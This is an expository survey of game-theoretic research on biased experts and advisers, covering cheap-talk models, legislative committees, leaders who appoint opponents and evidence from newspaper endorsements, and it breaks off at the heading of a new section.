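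In an experiment published in 2000, Block and colleagues compared two procedures and varied what one party knew about the other. In the adversarial procedure, the parties developed the facts while the decider stayed passive. In the inquisitorial procedure, the decider ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses. The party who deserved to lose held information that would discredit him. When his opponent knew nothing about it, the inquisitorial procedure brought out the truth more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the opponent had a clue about it, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures. One would expect this from Milgrom and Roberts's argument, since an advocate can expose a hidden fact only if he knows where to look.

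In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) also examined the cases in which the decisive fact never came out. Deciders did not draw inferences from silence as Shin's model assumes, and those in the adversarial version were more inclined to split the money equally. An equal split makes sense when both sides have produced evidence, but here it let a party who deserved nothing get half the money by keeping the decisive fact secret.

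These experiments compare procedures in a purer form than any country uses. Diamond and Zeisel point out that lawyers in continental courts also oppose each other, propose most of the evidence and may question witnesses after the judge has finished. They also note that a forceful American judge will sometimes take over the questioning. They suspect that the best arrangement may lie between the two extremes.

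## Two experts with opposite biases

The advocates in court could hide evidence but not forge it, whereas a legislature often cannot check what two committees or lobbies tell it about a policy's effects. A decision-maker who hears only one biased adviser under these conditions gets a coarse report, and the more biased he is, the coarser it gets. If she hears two who lean in opposite directions, she can sometimes learn everything they know, although the equilibria that achieve this can be fragile.

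Gilligan and Krehbiel published an early model of this kind in 1989, in which two committee members with opposed biases know the facts and report to a legislature. Under an open rule, the legislature can adopt any policy after hearing them, while under a closed rule it must choose between a member's proposal and the status quo. In the equilibrium Gilligan and Krehbiel described, the legislature learns only part of what the members know. More extreme committees reveal less in such models, a pattern Krehbiel later called the "outlier principle." *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) reports a laboratory test in which biased members still improved the legislature's decisions. The results also supported the outlier principle.

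Battaglini (1999) points out in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that Gilligan and Krehbiel never proved a fully informative equilibrium impossible. Whether one exists depends on when each expert speaks and how many issues the legislature has to decide.

### A second expert who can object

Suppose a legislature must decide what share of a transport budget to spend on roads, and the right share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Two committees know the right share, but the roads committee wants 10 points more and the rail committee wants 10 points less. The decision-maker is the member with the deciding vote, and everyone's loss is the square of the distance between the share chosen and the share they want. If she hears from only one committee, her typical error is about 18 points, compared with 29 if she hears from neither.

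In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), the experts speak in turn, and the second hears the first. The paper shows that the decision-maker always gains by consulting both experts if they lean in opposite directions. In one equilibrium with the numbers above, the roads committee names a share, and the rail committee either accepts it or argues for a share at least 20 points lower. The decision-maker then adopts whichever share the rail committee supports.

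Suppose the right share is 50, the roads committee wants 60, and the rail committee wants 40. If the roads committee says 50, the rail committee gains nothing by arguing for 30, because both are 10 points from its target. But if the roads committee claims 60, the rail committee can argue for 40 and get it, which leaves the roads committee 20 points from its own target instead of 10. A small exaggeration is no safer, because a claim of 52 lets the rail committee argue for 32, which is closer to its target than 52 is. Naming less than 50 would only move the decision further from 60, so the roads committee tells the truth.

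This fails near the bottom of the scale. If the roads committee names 15, the rail committee cannot argue for a share 20 points lower, so nothing deters the roads committee from exaggerating slightly. When the right share is below 20, the roads committee therefore says only that it is low, and the decision-maker spends 10 per cent on roads. Even so, her typical error over all cases falls from 18 points to less than 3. Krishna and Morgan prove that the experts cannot reveal everything if each speaks only once.

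They also show that a further round, in which the first expert can answer an objection, may bring out the rest. In this example, the rail committee could challenge any claim below 20. The roads committee would then have to back down to 0 or insist on twice its claim plus 20 points. Suppose it claimed 15, so insisting would mean 50. If the right share is only 5, the roads committee wants 15, which is closer to 0 than to 50, so it would back down. The rail committee foresees this and challenges, and the roads committee ends up with 0, which is worse for it than if it had admitted that the right share was 5.

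If the right share really is 15, the roads committee wants 25. Since 25 is as close to 50 as to 0, it is willing to insist. That would lead to a share of 50, and the rail committee wants 5, so it lets the claim stand. The rail committee must also be free to argue for more than the named share. Otherwise the roads committee could sometimes gain by starting too low and provoking a challenge.

Experts who lean the same way don't restrain each other like this. Suppose the second expert is a bridges committee that wants 5 points more than the right share. If the decision-maker consulted only this committee, her typical error would be about 13 points. If it exaggerates a little, the roads committee, which wants even more, has no reason to object. Krishna and Morgan find that consulting both experts is never better than consulting the less biased one alone, so she should ask only the bridges committee.

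### Separate reports

The result for experts who lean the same way changes if neither hears the other's report. The decision-maker can then adopt the lower of the two figures. If the bridges committee reports honestly, the roads committee gains nothing by claiming more, because she ignores the higher figure, and neither wants to claim less. But the committees could agree beforehand to add 5 points each. Both would gain, and neither would have a reason to break the agreement.

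Experts with opposite biases cannot make such a deal over a single number, because any share between their two targets that is better for one is worse for the other. Battaglini proves that when they report separately, there is an equilibrium in which they reveal everything if their biases add up to no more than half the length of the scale. The roads and rail committees easily meet this condition because their biases add up to 20 points.

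But that equilibrium requires the decision-maker to hold strange beliefs. Suppose the roads committee reports 60 and the rail committee reports 50. If the truth is 50, the roads committee is lying, and any decision between 50 and 70 would reward it. If the truth is 60, the rail committee is lying, and any decision between 40 and 60 would reward it. To deter both lies, the decision-maker must choose 40 or less, or 70 or more. That choice makes sense only if she believes both reports are wrong by at least 10 points.

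She can believe this only because, in equilibrium, the reports never differ. Battaglini therefore supposes that each expert has a tiny chance of observing a random state instead of the true one. If she then hears 50 and 60, she will think one expert has made a mistake and choose something in between. But that gives the roads committee a reason to say 60 when the truth is 50. However small the chance of error, this change rules out any equilibrium in which both experts simply report what they have seen. If both biases are large, it rules out every fully revealing equilibrium.

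The equilibrium in which the rail committee can object has a similar weakness. The decision-maker takes the rail committee's counterclaims at face value, which she can do as long as the committee never makes any. If the roads committee sometimes misread the evidence, the rail committee would sometimes object. The decision-maker would learn that these counterclaims are usually too low and start to correct for this, which would give the rail committee a reason to make them even lower.

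The direction of the experts' biases also affects which rule a legislature should adopt. In *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001), Krishna and Morgan find that with opposed committees the open rule can achieve full efficiency, while the closed rule never does. Suppose the status quo is 30 and the right share is 50. Under a closed rule, the roads committee can propose 60, and the decision-maker will accept because 60 is closer to 50 than 30 is. Even if she knows that 50 is right, she cannot choose it. If the committees lean the same way, every equilibrium is inefficient under either rule, but the closed rule does better. This resembles the one-expert case, where she often did better by letting a mildly biased adviser decide than by relying on his advice.

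### A different question for each expert

Most laws settle more than one issue. Battaglini (2002) shows that when a decision has two or more such dimensions, two experts can almost always reveal everything they know, even if their conflict with the decision-maker is very large.

In the simplest case, the decision has two dimensions, and each expert disagrees with the decision-maker about a different one. She asks each expert about the dimension on which he agrees with her and ignores whatever he says about the other. He can't influence the part of the decision on which they disagree, and he has no reason to lie about the rest.

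The method also works when the disagreements are less tidy. Suppose a clean-air bill must set how much carmakers have to cut emissions and how many years they have to do it. Both lobbies know that the right answers are a 30 per cent cut and 10 years, but the legislature does not. Whatever the right answers are, the environmentalists want a cut 4 percentage points deeper and a period 2 years shorter, while the carmakers want the right cut but 3 extra years. All of them care as much about one percentage point as about one year, and each one's loss is again the squared distance between the bill and what they want.

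The decision-maker uses the number of years that the environmentalists report. She sets the cut at half that number plus a figure the carmakers report. If both lobbies are honest, the environmentalists report 10 and the carmakers report 25, which gives the right bill.

The environmentalists would like a period of 8 years, but if they say 8, the cut falls to 29 per cent. If they are honest, they end up 4 points and 2 years from their target, for a loss of 16 + 4 = 20. If they say 8, they get the period they want but end up 5 points short on the cut, for a loss of 25. The carmakers can change only the cut, and they already agree with her about that.

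This works because she asks each lobby a question on which it can move the decision only at right angles to its bias. If an adviser's ideal is a distance b from hers and he moves the decision a distance t at right angles to that bias, his loss rises from b² to b² + t², so he does best with t = 0, however large b is. With several dimensions, the experts' biases should therefore point in different but not exactly opposite directions. If the biases lie along the same line, the method fails because both experts are trustworthy on the same question and neither is trustworthy on the other.

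Small mistakes do less damage here. The two reports answer different questions, so they cannot contradict each other and leave the decision-maker to work out what to believe. Battaglini also shows that, with squared losses, the experts cannot make a deal that holds without enforcement. For example, both lobbies would prefer a cut of 31 per cent over 11 years to the right bill, and they could get it if the environmentalists said 11 and the carmakers said 25.5. But if the other side kept to the deal, the environmentalists would do better to say 9.8, and the carmakers would do better to say 24.5. This protection would disappear if the lobbies could sign a binding contract or pay each other.

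Battaglini offers his result as an answer to a puzzle about the US Congress. If legislatures set up committees to learn from them, the outlier principle implies that committees should have views close to those of the whole chamber. Yet Krehbiel found that about a third had a statistically significant bias, and Londregan and Snyder found in 1994 that many committees were unrepresentative. In Battaglini's model, extreme committees can still be fully informative, because the direction of their bias matters, not its size.

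His opening example fits the mechanism less well. When the House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, supporters of tighter rules talked about health and the environment, and opponents talked almost entirely about jobs. The two sides supplied information on different dimensions, but each spoke about the subject on which it had the strongest bias. In the model, the legislature relies on each side for information about the subject on which that side has no bias.

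### Limits on the policy and noise in the evidence

Battaglini's method assumes that there are no upper or lower limits on what the right policy could be. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, show how the method can fail when there are limits. Suppose a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education than she does, a right-wing analyst wants more for the military, and neither is biased about healthcare. Under Battaglini's method, she would take the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one.

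Suppose the right division is 40 for education, 50 for the military and 10 for healthcare. The left-wing analyst honestly reports 50 for the military, but the right-wing analyst reports 60 for education. These add up to 110, which is more than the whole budget of 100. The policymaker knows that at least one report is false, but not which. She still has to choose a division, and as in the one-dimensional case, her choice may reward an analyst who lied.

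Ambrus and Takahashi find that full revelation is still possible if the biases are small compared with the range of possible policies. If the biases are very large, it is possible only when they point in similar directions, and the shape of the range determines what counts as similar. Ambrus and Takahashi also consider a stricter requirement, that a small discrepancy between the reports should have only a small effect on the decision-maker's beliefs. If the range of policies is two-dimensional with a smooth edge, even small biases rule out a fully revealing equilibrium that meets this requirement, unless they point in the same direction. Still, under mild conditions, two experts whose biases are not exactly opposed can always tell her something useful, even if both are extremely biased.

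Experts may also observe the state with some error every time, not just occasionally. In *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (2004), Battaglini found that full revelation is then impossible. The decision-maker would like to average many reports to reduce the noise, but the more she combines, the less truthful each one becomes. The loss shrinks towards zero as the experts' information improves or their number grows.

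In *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, Ambrus and Lu (2013) also defend the optimistic view. If the range of possible states is large enough, some equilibria come arbitrarily close to full revelation as the noise in the experts' information shrinks. In some versions of the model, the experts must report through a mediator. Ambrus and Lu conclude that with a large range of states, consulting several imperfect experts can be strictly better than handing the decision to one of them.

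Real experts might not settle on such an equilibrium. In *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, Lu asks which equilibria survive when the players may hold many different beliefs about the noise, and finds that only those with partial revelation do. The experts report intervals, as a single expert does, and a larger range of states does not help. The decision-maker still benefits from consulting experts with small, opposite biases, so this part of Krishna and Morgan's advice is more robust than the prospect of learning everything.

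*Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria*, a laboratory study of the two-dimensional version, provides similar evidence. Participants followed the predicted equilibrium less closely when, in some states, the experimenters removed the neat match between experts and dimensions. Adherence largely recovered when the experimenters limited the experts' messages so that their reports could never contradict each other. Limiting the messages did not help when contradictions were still possible and the equilibrium depended on implausible beliefs.

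### Dropping an ally to keep an expert honest

In the model of Migrow and colleagues, a leader can consult a less informed ally, a better informed but more biased adviser, or both. The two advisers report at the same time, and each has his own noisy evidence, so neither can expose the other's lies. Their honesty therefore depends on how far a false report would move the leader's decision, not on whether they lean the same way or opposite ways.

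The right policy x is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The leader makes one observation, which is "yes" with probability x and "no" otherwise, like asking one randomly chosen voter when x is the share in favour. The informed adviser and the ally each make a separate observation of the same kind, but the ally's result is sometimes reversed.

If she has k reliable observations, her best decision is (number of yeses + 1)/(k + 2), so a single false report moves it by 1/(k + 2). An adviser who wants a decision b higher than she does is tempted to report a "no" as a "yes". But if the lie moves the decision by more than 2b, the decision overshoots his target by more than b, and he is worse off than if he had told the truth. He is therefore honest as long as b is no more than 1/(2(k + 2)).

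Suppose the informed adviser has a bias of 0.12, so an honest report leaves the leader's decision 0.12 away from the one he wants. If she consults only him, she has two observations, and a lie would move her decision by 0.25. That would overshoot his target by 0.13, so he tells the truth. If she also listened to an equally well informed ally, she would have three observations, so each report would count for less and a lie would move her decision by only 0.2. He would then overshoot by 0.08, so he would lie.

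An ally whose evidence is reversed one time in ten has a slightly weaker effect. By Migrow and colleagues' formulas, the informed adviser stays honest up to a bias of about 0.110 if the decision-maker also consults this ally, and up to 0.125 if she doesn't. The ally stays honest up to a bias of about 0.075 if she consults both, and 0.096 if she consults only him. The table assumes that the ally's bias is 0.05 and that each consultation has a small cost, which is not included in the losses.

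| Informed adviser's bias | Whom she should consult | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.110 | Both | 0.037 |
| 0.110 to 0.125 | The informed adviser | 0.042 |
| Above 0.125 | The ally | 0.047 |

Without any advice, the decision-maker's loss would be 0.056. When the better-informed adviser's bias rises past 0.110, she can no longer get honest reports from both advisers, so she keeps him and drops the ally, even though the ally's views have not changed. If she kept listening to the ally, the better-informed adviser's reports would become worthless and her loss would be 0.047 instead of 0.042. Once the better-informed adviser's bias passes 0.125, he would lie even if she consulted nobody else, so she consults the ally again.

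The middle range is narrow, but it doesn't depend on yes-or-no evidence. Migrow and colleagues also study a case where each adviser sees a number close to the true state, and the informed adviser's number is much more precise. With the ally's bias again at 0.05, the leader can consult both advisers until the informed adviser's bias reaches about 0.113. She then relies on the informed adviser alone until about 0.12, when she switches to the ally. At that point the informed adviser could still tell her something, but his reports are so coarse that she learns more from the ally. The middle range is smaller, but still exists, if the ally can randomly mix honest and false reports.

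Suppose the leader is unsure how biased the informed adviser is and at first consults only him. If she comes to think it more likely that he is no more biased than the ally, she may start consulting the ally as well. The informed adviser's reports will then be worthless if he turns out to be the more biased type, but she accepts that risk because the ally's evidence makes up for it.

Migrow and colleagues apply the model to new leaders who inherit experienced officials. In 2008 Barack Obama kept Robert Gates, George W. Bush's defence secretary, despite the two administrations' differences over Iraq. In 2019 Boris Johnson made Dominic Cummings his most senior adviser. Cummings shared his commitment to Brexit but, by their account, had no policy experience. They argue that Johnson would have done better without Cummings, because his presence stopped other advisers from being honest. As evidence,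 they cite open conflict, such as Cummings's dismissal of an aide to the chancellor, Sajid Javid, who then resigned. This mechanism differs from the one in the model, where the ally does harm merely by being a second source.

In an earlier version of the paper, Park and Squintani (2024) also let the leader delegate the decision. She delegates only to the ally, and only if he leans the same way as the informed adviser. The ally's views then fall between hers and the adviser's, so he may get honest reports from an adviser who would lie to her. If the ally's bias is small enough, she gains more from what he learns than she loses by letting him decide.

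## Leaders who appoint or rely on opponents

In most of the models so far, the decision-maker needs to convince only herself. Political leaders usually also need something from other people, such as votes or a foreign government's consent. An opponent's involvement can help by influencing what those people believe or do, even if he tells the leader nothing new.

In *Delegating to Enemies*, Gersen and Vermeule (2012) propose an "enemy principle" to go alongside the ally principle. They argue that in certain cases a decision-maker does better by delegating to enemies or potential enemies, which they define broadly to include agents whose preferences are uncertain when she delegates.

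One example is the law clerk who disagrees with the judge. Clerks to US Supreme Court justices research cases and draft opinions. Some justices hire only clerks who share their ideology. Others, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by Harvard Law School, recognise that, given the constraints of the job, a hard-working opponent can be worth more than a slightly less hard-working ally.

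Hiring a clerk with opposing views is an exception to the ally principle only if the disagreement itself makes the clerk work harder. The principle applies to people who differ only in their preferences, so a justice who hires the more diligent applicant despite his politics does not contradict it. The Journal's writer suggests that disagreement may have this effect, because a clerk who knows that the justice distrusts his legal theories has to prove himself. The adviser in Che and Kartik's model works harder for a similar reason, to avoid the decision-maker's suspicion.

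Antonin Scalia, a conservative justice, typically hired one liberal clerk each term to work with three conservatives. But Dorf (2016) notes in *Two Cheers for Counterclerks* that Scalia did not want this "counterclerk" to challenge his fundamental assumptions. The clerk could presumably tell him that an argument failed even given his assumptions, but not that he should start from different ones. The arrangement carried little risk because Scalia still cast the vote himself.

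Most justices now seem to prefer allies. The American Prospect's *Changing Clerks* reports that justices have become more likely to hire clerks who share their ideology, and that clerks write more of the opinions. The two trends may be connected, since justices who delegate more writing have to rely more on the clerk's good faith.

### Why a hawk can make peace

Sometimes the leader is the adviser and the voters decide. The leader knows more than they do about what a policy will achieve, but needs their approval. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) uses this to explain why "unlikely" politicians sometimes make major policy changes. Richard Nixon, for example, had a long record of anti-communism when he opened relations with Communist China in the early 1970s.

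The simplest version of the model, in Cukierman and Tommasi's 1995 draft, is a referendum. Suppose a country is in a territorial dispute. Its leader can propose giving up a region (−1), annexing another (+1), or leaving the border alone (0). He knows whether peace is on offer or war is coming, but the voters don't. Everyone wants the policy as close as possible to their own ideal, which depends on the circumstances. A hawk's ideal is always 0.6 above the typical voter's, and a dove's is always 0.6 below it. These numbers are invented.

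| Circumstances | Chance | Voters' ideal | Hawk's ideal and proposal | Dove's ideal and proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace is on offer | 10% | −1.2 | −0.6: give up the region | −1.8: give up the region |
| Ordinary times | 80% | 0 | 0.6: annex | −0.6: give up the region |
| War is coming | 10% | 1.2 | 1.8: annex | 0.6: annex |

Suppose a hawk proposes giving up the region. Voters know that he would normally rather annex a region, so they conclude that peace must be on offer and approve the proposal.

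Now suppose a dove makes the same proposal. He would also make it in ordinary times, so the chance that peace is on offer is only 0.1/0.9, or 11 per cent. Giving up the region brings the policy one unit closer to the voters' ideal if peace is on offer, but takes it one unit further away in ordinary times. The voters would therefore agree only if they thought peace was more likely than not to be on offer, so they refuse.

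When peace is on offer, the dove knows as much as the hawk and wants the same withdrawal, but only the hawk can get it approved. For the same reason, only the dove could persuade the voters to annex territory before a war. Calvert's advisers were also persuasive when they recommended against their own leaning. Cukierman and Tommasi point out that Calvert assumed biased sources rarely contradict their leaning, whereas in their model this follows from what the leader wants.

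The result holds only if the politicians' ideals are moderately far from the voters'. If they were less than 0.5 away, the dove would leave the border alone in ordinary times, so the voters could trust him too. If they were more than 0.7 away, the hawk would keep the region even when peace was on offer. Peace must also rarely be on offer. If it were on offer more than a third of the time, and war were equally likely, the voters would accept a withdrawal from either politician.

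The voters also need their veto to benefit from the hawk. With it, they gain an average of 0.1 from having him in office, because he gives up the region when peace is on offer and they block all his annexations. If he could act alone, he would also annex territory in ordinary times, and they would be 0.6 worse off on average than if the border never moved.

Cowen and Sutter (1998) offer a similar explanation in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*. On some issues, everyone could agree on a policy if they knew the facts, while on others their different values would still divide them. Politicians know which kind an issue is, but voters do not. A left-wing president's support for a left-wing policy might therefore reflect only his values, while a right-wing president's support for it is a credible sign that the facts favour it.

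### Elections and real reversals

Cukierman and Tommasi also model an election in which the incumbent commits to a policy before facing a challenger. A hawk who proposes a dovish policy wins votes by moving closer to the centre. But he also gives voters a reason to think that circumstances favour dovish policies, which makes the dovish challenger more attractive.

The move to the centre matters more if parties change position for internal reasons more than circumstances change, because voters then infer less about circumstances from the proposal. In that case, moderately dovish policies are more likely to come from doves, but very dovish ones are more likely to come from hawks. The hawk in the referendum succeeds because his proposal convinces voters that circumstances have changed, whereas the hawk in the election does better if his proposal mostly doesn't convince them of this.

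As evidence, Cukierman and Tommasi list leaders who reversed their own or their party's positions. Menachem Begin spent ten years opposing land-for-peace deals, then, as Israel's prime minister, returned the whole Sinai peninsula to Egypt at the end of the 1970s. Carlos Menem, whose Peronist party stood for protectionism and state spending, opened up Argentina's economy and privatised its industries. The paper also cites Williamson and Haggard's review of 13 market reforms. Right-wing governments carried out only three of them, and two of those governments were military dictatorships, which did not need voters' approval.

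A list like this cannot show how often unlikely politicians try such policies and fail, or how often likely ones succeed. Cukierman and Tommasi themselves mention Margaret Thatcher, who privatised British industries as her party's supporters would have expected.

Some of the cases also have a political explanation. Menem's predecessor, Raúl Alfonsín, tried to privatise industries too, and trade unions linked to the Peronists were among his fiercest opponents. Menem may have succeeded because the unions were less willing to fight a Peronist president, whether or not voters had learned anything from his change of course.

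### Hearing of a mistake in time

A leader who answers to voters also has reason to want surprising advice before she commits. Myers argues that this makes Calvert's model especially relevant to foreign policy, where the public holds leaders responsible for mistakes. A biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation warns the leader of a proposal's harmful consequences while she can still drop it. Myers thinks a neutral adviser cannot give her the same warning. Myers illustrates the argument with three historical decisions.

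For a president inclined to send troops abroad, such a warning would be an objection from her most hawkish general. But accountability to voters can also change whom she should ask. If voters would punish a failed war much more severely than a missed opportunity, she may stay out by default, and the surprising advice that could change her decision would be a dove's support for the operation.

### An opponent as a commitment

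An opponent can also help a leader by limiting what she can agree to. Anesi and Seidmann cite a 1985 paper by Vickers in which a leader can benefit from appointing a more biased agent because other players respond to him. His bias is useful even if everyone knows all the facts.

Suppose a mayor is negotiating with the regional government over her city's contribution to a flood barrier. The barrier is worth 8 million to the city, and the region will accept any contribution of at least 2 million. If the two sides split the difference, the city pays 5 million. If she instead sends a budget officer who thinks the barrier is worth only 5 million, he will agree to at most 5 million. Splitting the difference then gives a contribution of 3.5 million, which saves the city 1.5 million.

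He has told her nothing about floods, and he helps only because the region believes she will not overrule him. If she could easily replace him or sign a different deal, the region would hold out for 5 million. He can also be too opposed. If he thought the barrier was worth less than 2 million, there would be no deal, and the city would lose a barrier worth building.

Unlike a commitment, advice can be useful even if the leader is free to ignore it, so a leader who wants both may need two different people. Malis (2023), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, notes that existing explanations of top appointments stress their value in tying a leader's hands during international bargaining or shielding the leader from criticism at home. In the 2024 version, Malis finds a tension between a leader's aims, which include deterring foreign aggression and getting accurate advice. A hawkish defence secretary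 may frighten a rival state, but the president should discount his advice that an attack is necessary.

### What an opponent can do with power

An agent with the authority to act can do more harm than an adviser, because the decision-maker may not be able to ignore what the agent does. *Administrative Sabotage*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes how US presidents and their appointees have used budgets, regulations and positions taken in court to undermine the programmes they administer. It treats this as more destructive and more permanent than ordinary maladministration. Such an appointee is an enemy to the legislature that created the programme, though he may be the president's ally.

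Someone else's review of an agent's decisions can change which bias is useful. *Political Agency, Oversight, and Bias* (Turner, 2019) considers a principal whose agent makes policy and can invest effort in its quality, while an overseer, such as a court, reviews the agent's decisions. If the review gives the agent more reason to invest effort, the principal benefits from an agent whose bias is opposite to the overseer's. A president facing a court that leans one way may therefore want an agency head who leans the other way, even if the president leans neither way. Jo's legislature also wanted offsetting biases, but to bring the final policy closer to its own view, whereas Turner's principal gets better work from the agent, provided the review is effective.

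The decision-maker can also restrain an agent by limiting his choices. Anesi and Seidmann study this when there are only a few possible states, and distinguish two versions of the ally principle: that the decision-maker should appoint the less biased agent, and that she should give a less biased agent more freedom. The first always holds in their model, but the second can fail.

Suppose the best height for a flood wall is 2, 3, 4 or 5 metres, each equally likely, and the mayor lets an engineer choose from a list of permitted heights. The engineer knows the best height but always wants a higher wall. If he wants up to half a metre more, she can list the four heights and he will choose the right one. If he wants 0.75 metres more, he would rather build 3 metres than 2 when 2 is right. Her best list is then 2.25, 3.25, 4.25 and 5.25 metres. With this list he has no reason to choose the next height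 up, but every wall is 25 centimetres too high.

If he wants a metre more, an optimal list is 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 metres, and every wall is half a metre too high. The mayor is worse off with the more biased engineer, but she still gives him the same number of choices, each of them higher.

In both cases she has to forbid the heights in between, because he would use them to compromise in his own favour. Anesi and Seidmann compare this to a judge's instructions to a jury. Jurors who are unsure whether a defendant committed murder may be tempted to convict him of a lesser offence as a compromise. The judge therefore tells them to convict him of an offence only if they agree that he committed it.

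An opponent who knows less can also be the better agent. Suppose another engineer also wants a metre more than the mayor, but cannot tell whether the best height is 3 or 4 metres. The mayor can offer him 2.25, 3.75 and 5.25 metres. The gaps are wider, so he is less tempted to exaggerate, and she can keep the heights closer to what she wants. Her typical error is about 43 centimetres, compared with 50 for the fully informed engineer. Anesi and Seidmann find that whenever there are at least four states, some less expert agent beats an equally biased expert if the bias is neither very small nor very large. Evidence that political appointees know less than career officials therefore doesn't prove that leaders sacrifice good decisions for loyalty.

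### Why appointments are weak evidence

Leaders may appoint opponents for reasons other than learning from them. A rival who joins the cabinet can bring his supporters' votes, and he will find it harder to attack his own government. Migrow and colleagues attribute Barack Obama's decision to keep Robert Gates, his Republican predecessor's defence secretary, to Gates's experience. But Obama, as a new Democratic president, might also have kept Gates to protect himself from criticism over national security, and the appointment alone does not show which reason mattered.

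One way to tell these motives apart is to ask whether the opponent would still be useful if nobody knew about him. An adviser can inform a leader in private, but he can win her votes, shield her from critics or strengthen her position in negotiations only if the appointment is public. Scalia's liberal clerks are therefore better evidence for the value of an opponent's work than most cabinet appointments, since a clerk brings a justice no votes and very little protection from critics.

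How a leader treats an opponent after appointing him also helps show why she chose him. If she wants to learn from him, she can be expected to let him see the evidence before she decides, and to change her mind sometimes when he says something unexpected. If she wants him only for cover, she has no reason to do either.

George Ball was Lyndon Johnson's designated in-house sceptic during the Vietnam War. History News Network's *History Suggests Biden Should Ditch His Yes-Men* describes Johnson as mostly intolerant of dissent on the war, although some historians think he listened to serious warnings before he escalated it. By Myers's argument, Johnson could have learned little from the mere fact that Ball objected, because objecting was Ball's role. He could have learned more by weighing Ball's reasons, or from an objection by one of the war's supporters.

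## Voters who hear a source speak against its own side

In Cukierman and Tommasi's model of a referendum, voters believe a hawk's proposal to give up territory because he would normally oppose it. Two bodies of research test whether real voters respond this way, one on newspaper endorsements of presidential candidates and the other on politicians who correct a false rumour that helps their own party.

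### Newspaper endorsements in 2000 and 2004

Newspaper endorsements fit Calvert's model well. The editors have followed the campaign closely, they reduce what they know to a single name, and most readers have some idea which way the paper leans. If readers take that leaning into account, a left-leaning paper should persuade more of them by endorsing the Republican than by endorsing the Democrat.

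Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, tested this on two US presidential elections. The main difficulty is that people choose papers they agree with, so most readers of a paper that endorses the Democrat would vote for him anyway. To address this, they used the National Annenberg Election Survey, which asked hundreds of people a day in the months before each election how they would vote and which newspaper they read most. For each paper, they compared readers who answered before its endorsement with readers who answered after it, adjusting for daily changes in national opinion. Of the 32,014 people in their sample, about 3,800 answered after the endorsement.

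They measured a newspaper's leaning by estimating how likely it was to endorse the Democrat, based mainly on how many of its readers already supported him and which company owned it. In 2000, 75 per cent of *New York Times* readers supported Al Gore, and papers with the same owner tended to endorse Democrats, so the estimate for the *Times* was 90 per cent. The estimate for the *Dallas Morning News* was 17 per cent.

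The next step was to turn these chances into a measure of credibility. In Knight and Chiang's model, a paper endorses Gore if its evidence that he is better than George W. Bush is above some threshold p, which is higher for papers further to the right. If the evidence follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average strength of the evidence behind a Gore endorsement is

φ(p)/(1 − Φ(p)),

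where φ(p) is the height of the curve at p and Φ(p) is the share of it below p. This works out at about 0.2 for the *New York Times*. For the *Denver Post*, which endorsed Gore although its estimated chance of doing so was only 35 per cent, it is about 1.06.

Knight and Chiang found that each unit of credibility persuaded 2.9 per cent of a paper's readers to support the candidate it endorsed. The table gives their estimates for some of the largest papers in 2000.

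| Newspaper | Estimated chance of endorsing Gore | Endorsed | Readers won over |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 90% | Gore | 0.5% |
| *Dallas Morning News* | 17% | Bush | 0.9% |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 36% | Bush | 1.7% |
| *Washington Post* | 54% | Gore | 2.1% |
| *Chicago Sun-Times* | 58% | Bush | 2.7% |
| *Denver Post* | 35% | Gore | 3.1% |

When Brown University (2011) announced the published version of the study, it also reported that the least credible endorsements influenced less than 1 per cent of readers.

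Each figure in the last column is the paper's credibility multiplied by the same 2.9 per cent, not a separate measurement of its readers. The margin of error on that 2.9 per cent is wide enough that the *Denver Post* could have won over anywhere from about 0.4 to 5.8 per cent of its readers.

A newspaper whose readers allow fully for its bias cannot help either party on average. By the same formula, the *New York Times* would have won over about 5 per cent of its readers by endorsing Bush, but only about half a per cent by endorsing Gore. It had a nine in ten chance of endorsing Gore, so the two effects roughly cancel out on average. If readers took endorsements at face value, the newspaper would help Democrats overall. When Knight and Chiang estimated the effects of an endorsement's credibility and of the endorsement itself together, they found a clear effect only for credibility. Their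 estimate of the face-value effect is imprecise, though, and does not rule out an effect of about 1 per cent of readers.

When Knight and Chiang looked only at people who called themselves moderates, the effect of credibility was larger, at 5.1 per cent per unit. So endorsements by strongly partisan papers probably don't do little just because most of their readers have already made up their minds. Local events, such as a visit by the candidate, could also have influenced both a paper and its readers. Allowing for a separate trend among each paper's readers reduces the effect to 2.3 per cent and weakens the evidence for it.

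The result is less secure for 2000, the year in the table, than for 2004. Estimated separately for each year, the effect is 4.7 per cent per unit in 2004 and 1.5 per cent in 2000, and the 2000 figure could be due to chance. Surprising endorsements may also reach more readers through extra news coverage.

Even if readers discount for bias, the survey cannot show that they vote better as a result. Testing that would require knowing which candidate would have served them better.

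In *Surprise me if you can*, Casas, Fawaz and Trindade (2014) used a different measure, prices on Intrade, where people bet on who would win elections. They counted an endorsement as a surprise if the newspaper had not traditionally endorsed the candidate's party. Surprising endorsements changed the odds most, but only if the candidate's ideas fitted the policies the newspaper usually praised. If a newspaper that praised conservative policies endorsed a liberal, the odds did not change.

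This counts against Calvert's argument, which implies that such an endorsement should be the most persuasive. One possible reason is that people attribute the endorsement to something other than the candidate's merits, such as a quarrel or a new owner. Market prices also reflect what traders expect voters to do, which may differ from how voters respond.

In 2008 the *Chicago Tribune* endorsed a Democrat for president for the first time. Such surprises were much more common in 2016. The Conversation's *Why newspaper endorsements might matter more in this election* noted during the campaign that none of the 50 largest papers had endorsed Donald Trump, although several had endorsed the previous Republican candidate. Trump still won, which is consistent with Knight and Chiang's findings because everything else in a campaign can easily outweigh an effect on a few per cent of newspaper readers.

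### The "death panel" rumour

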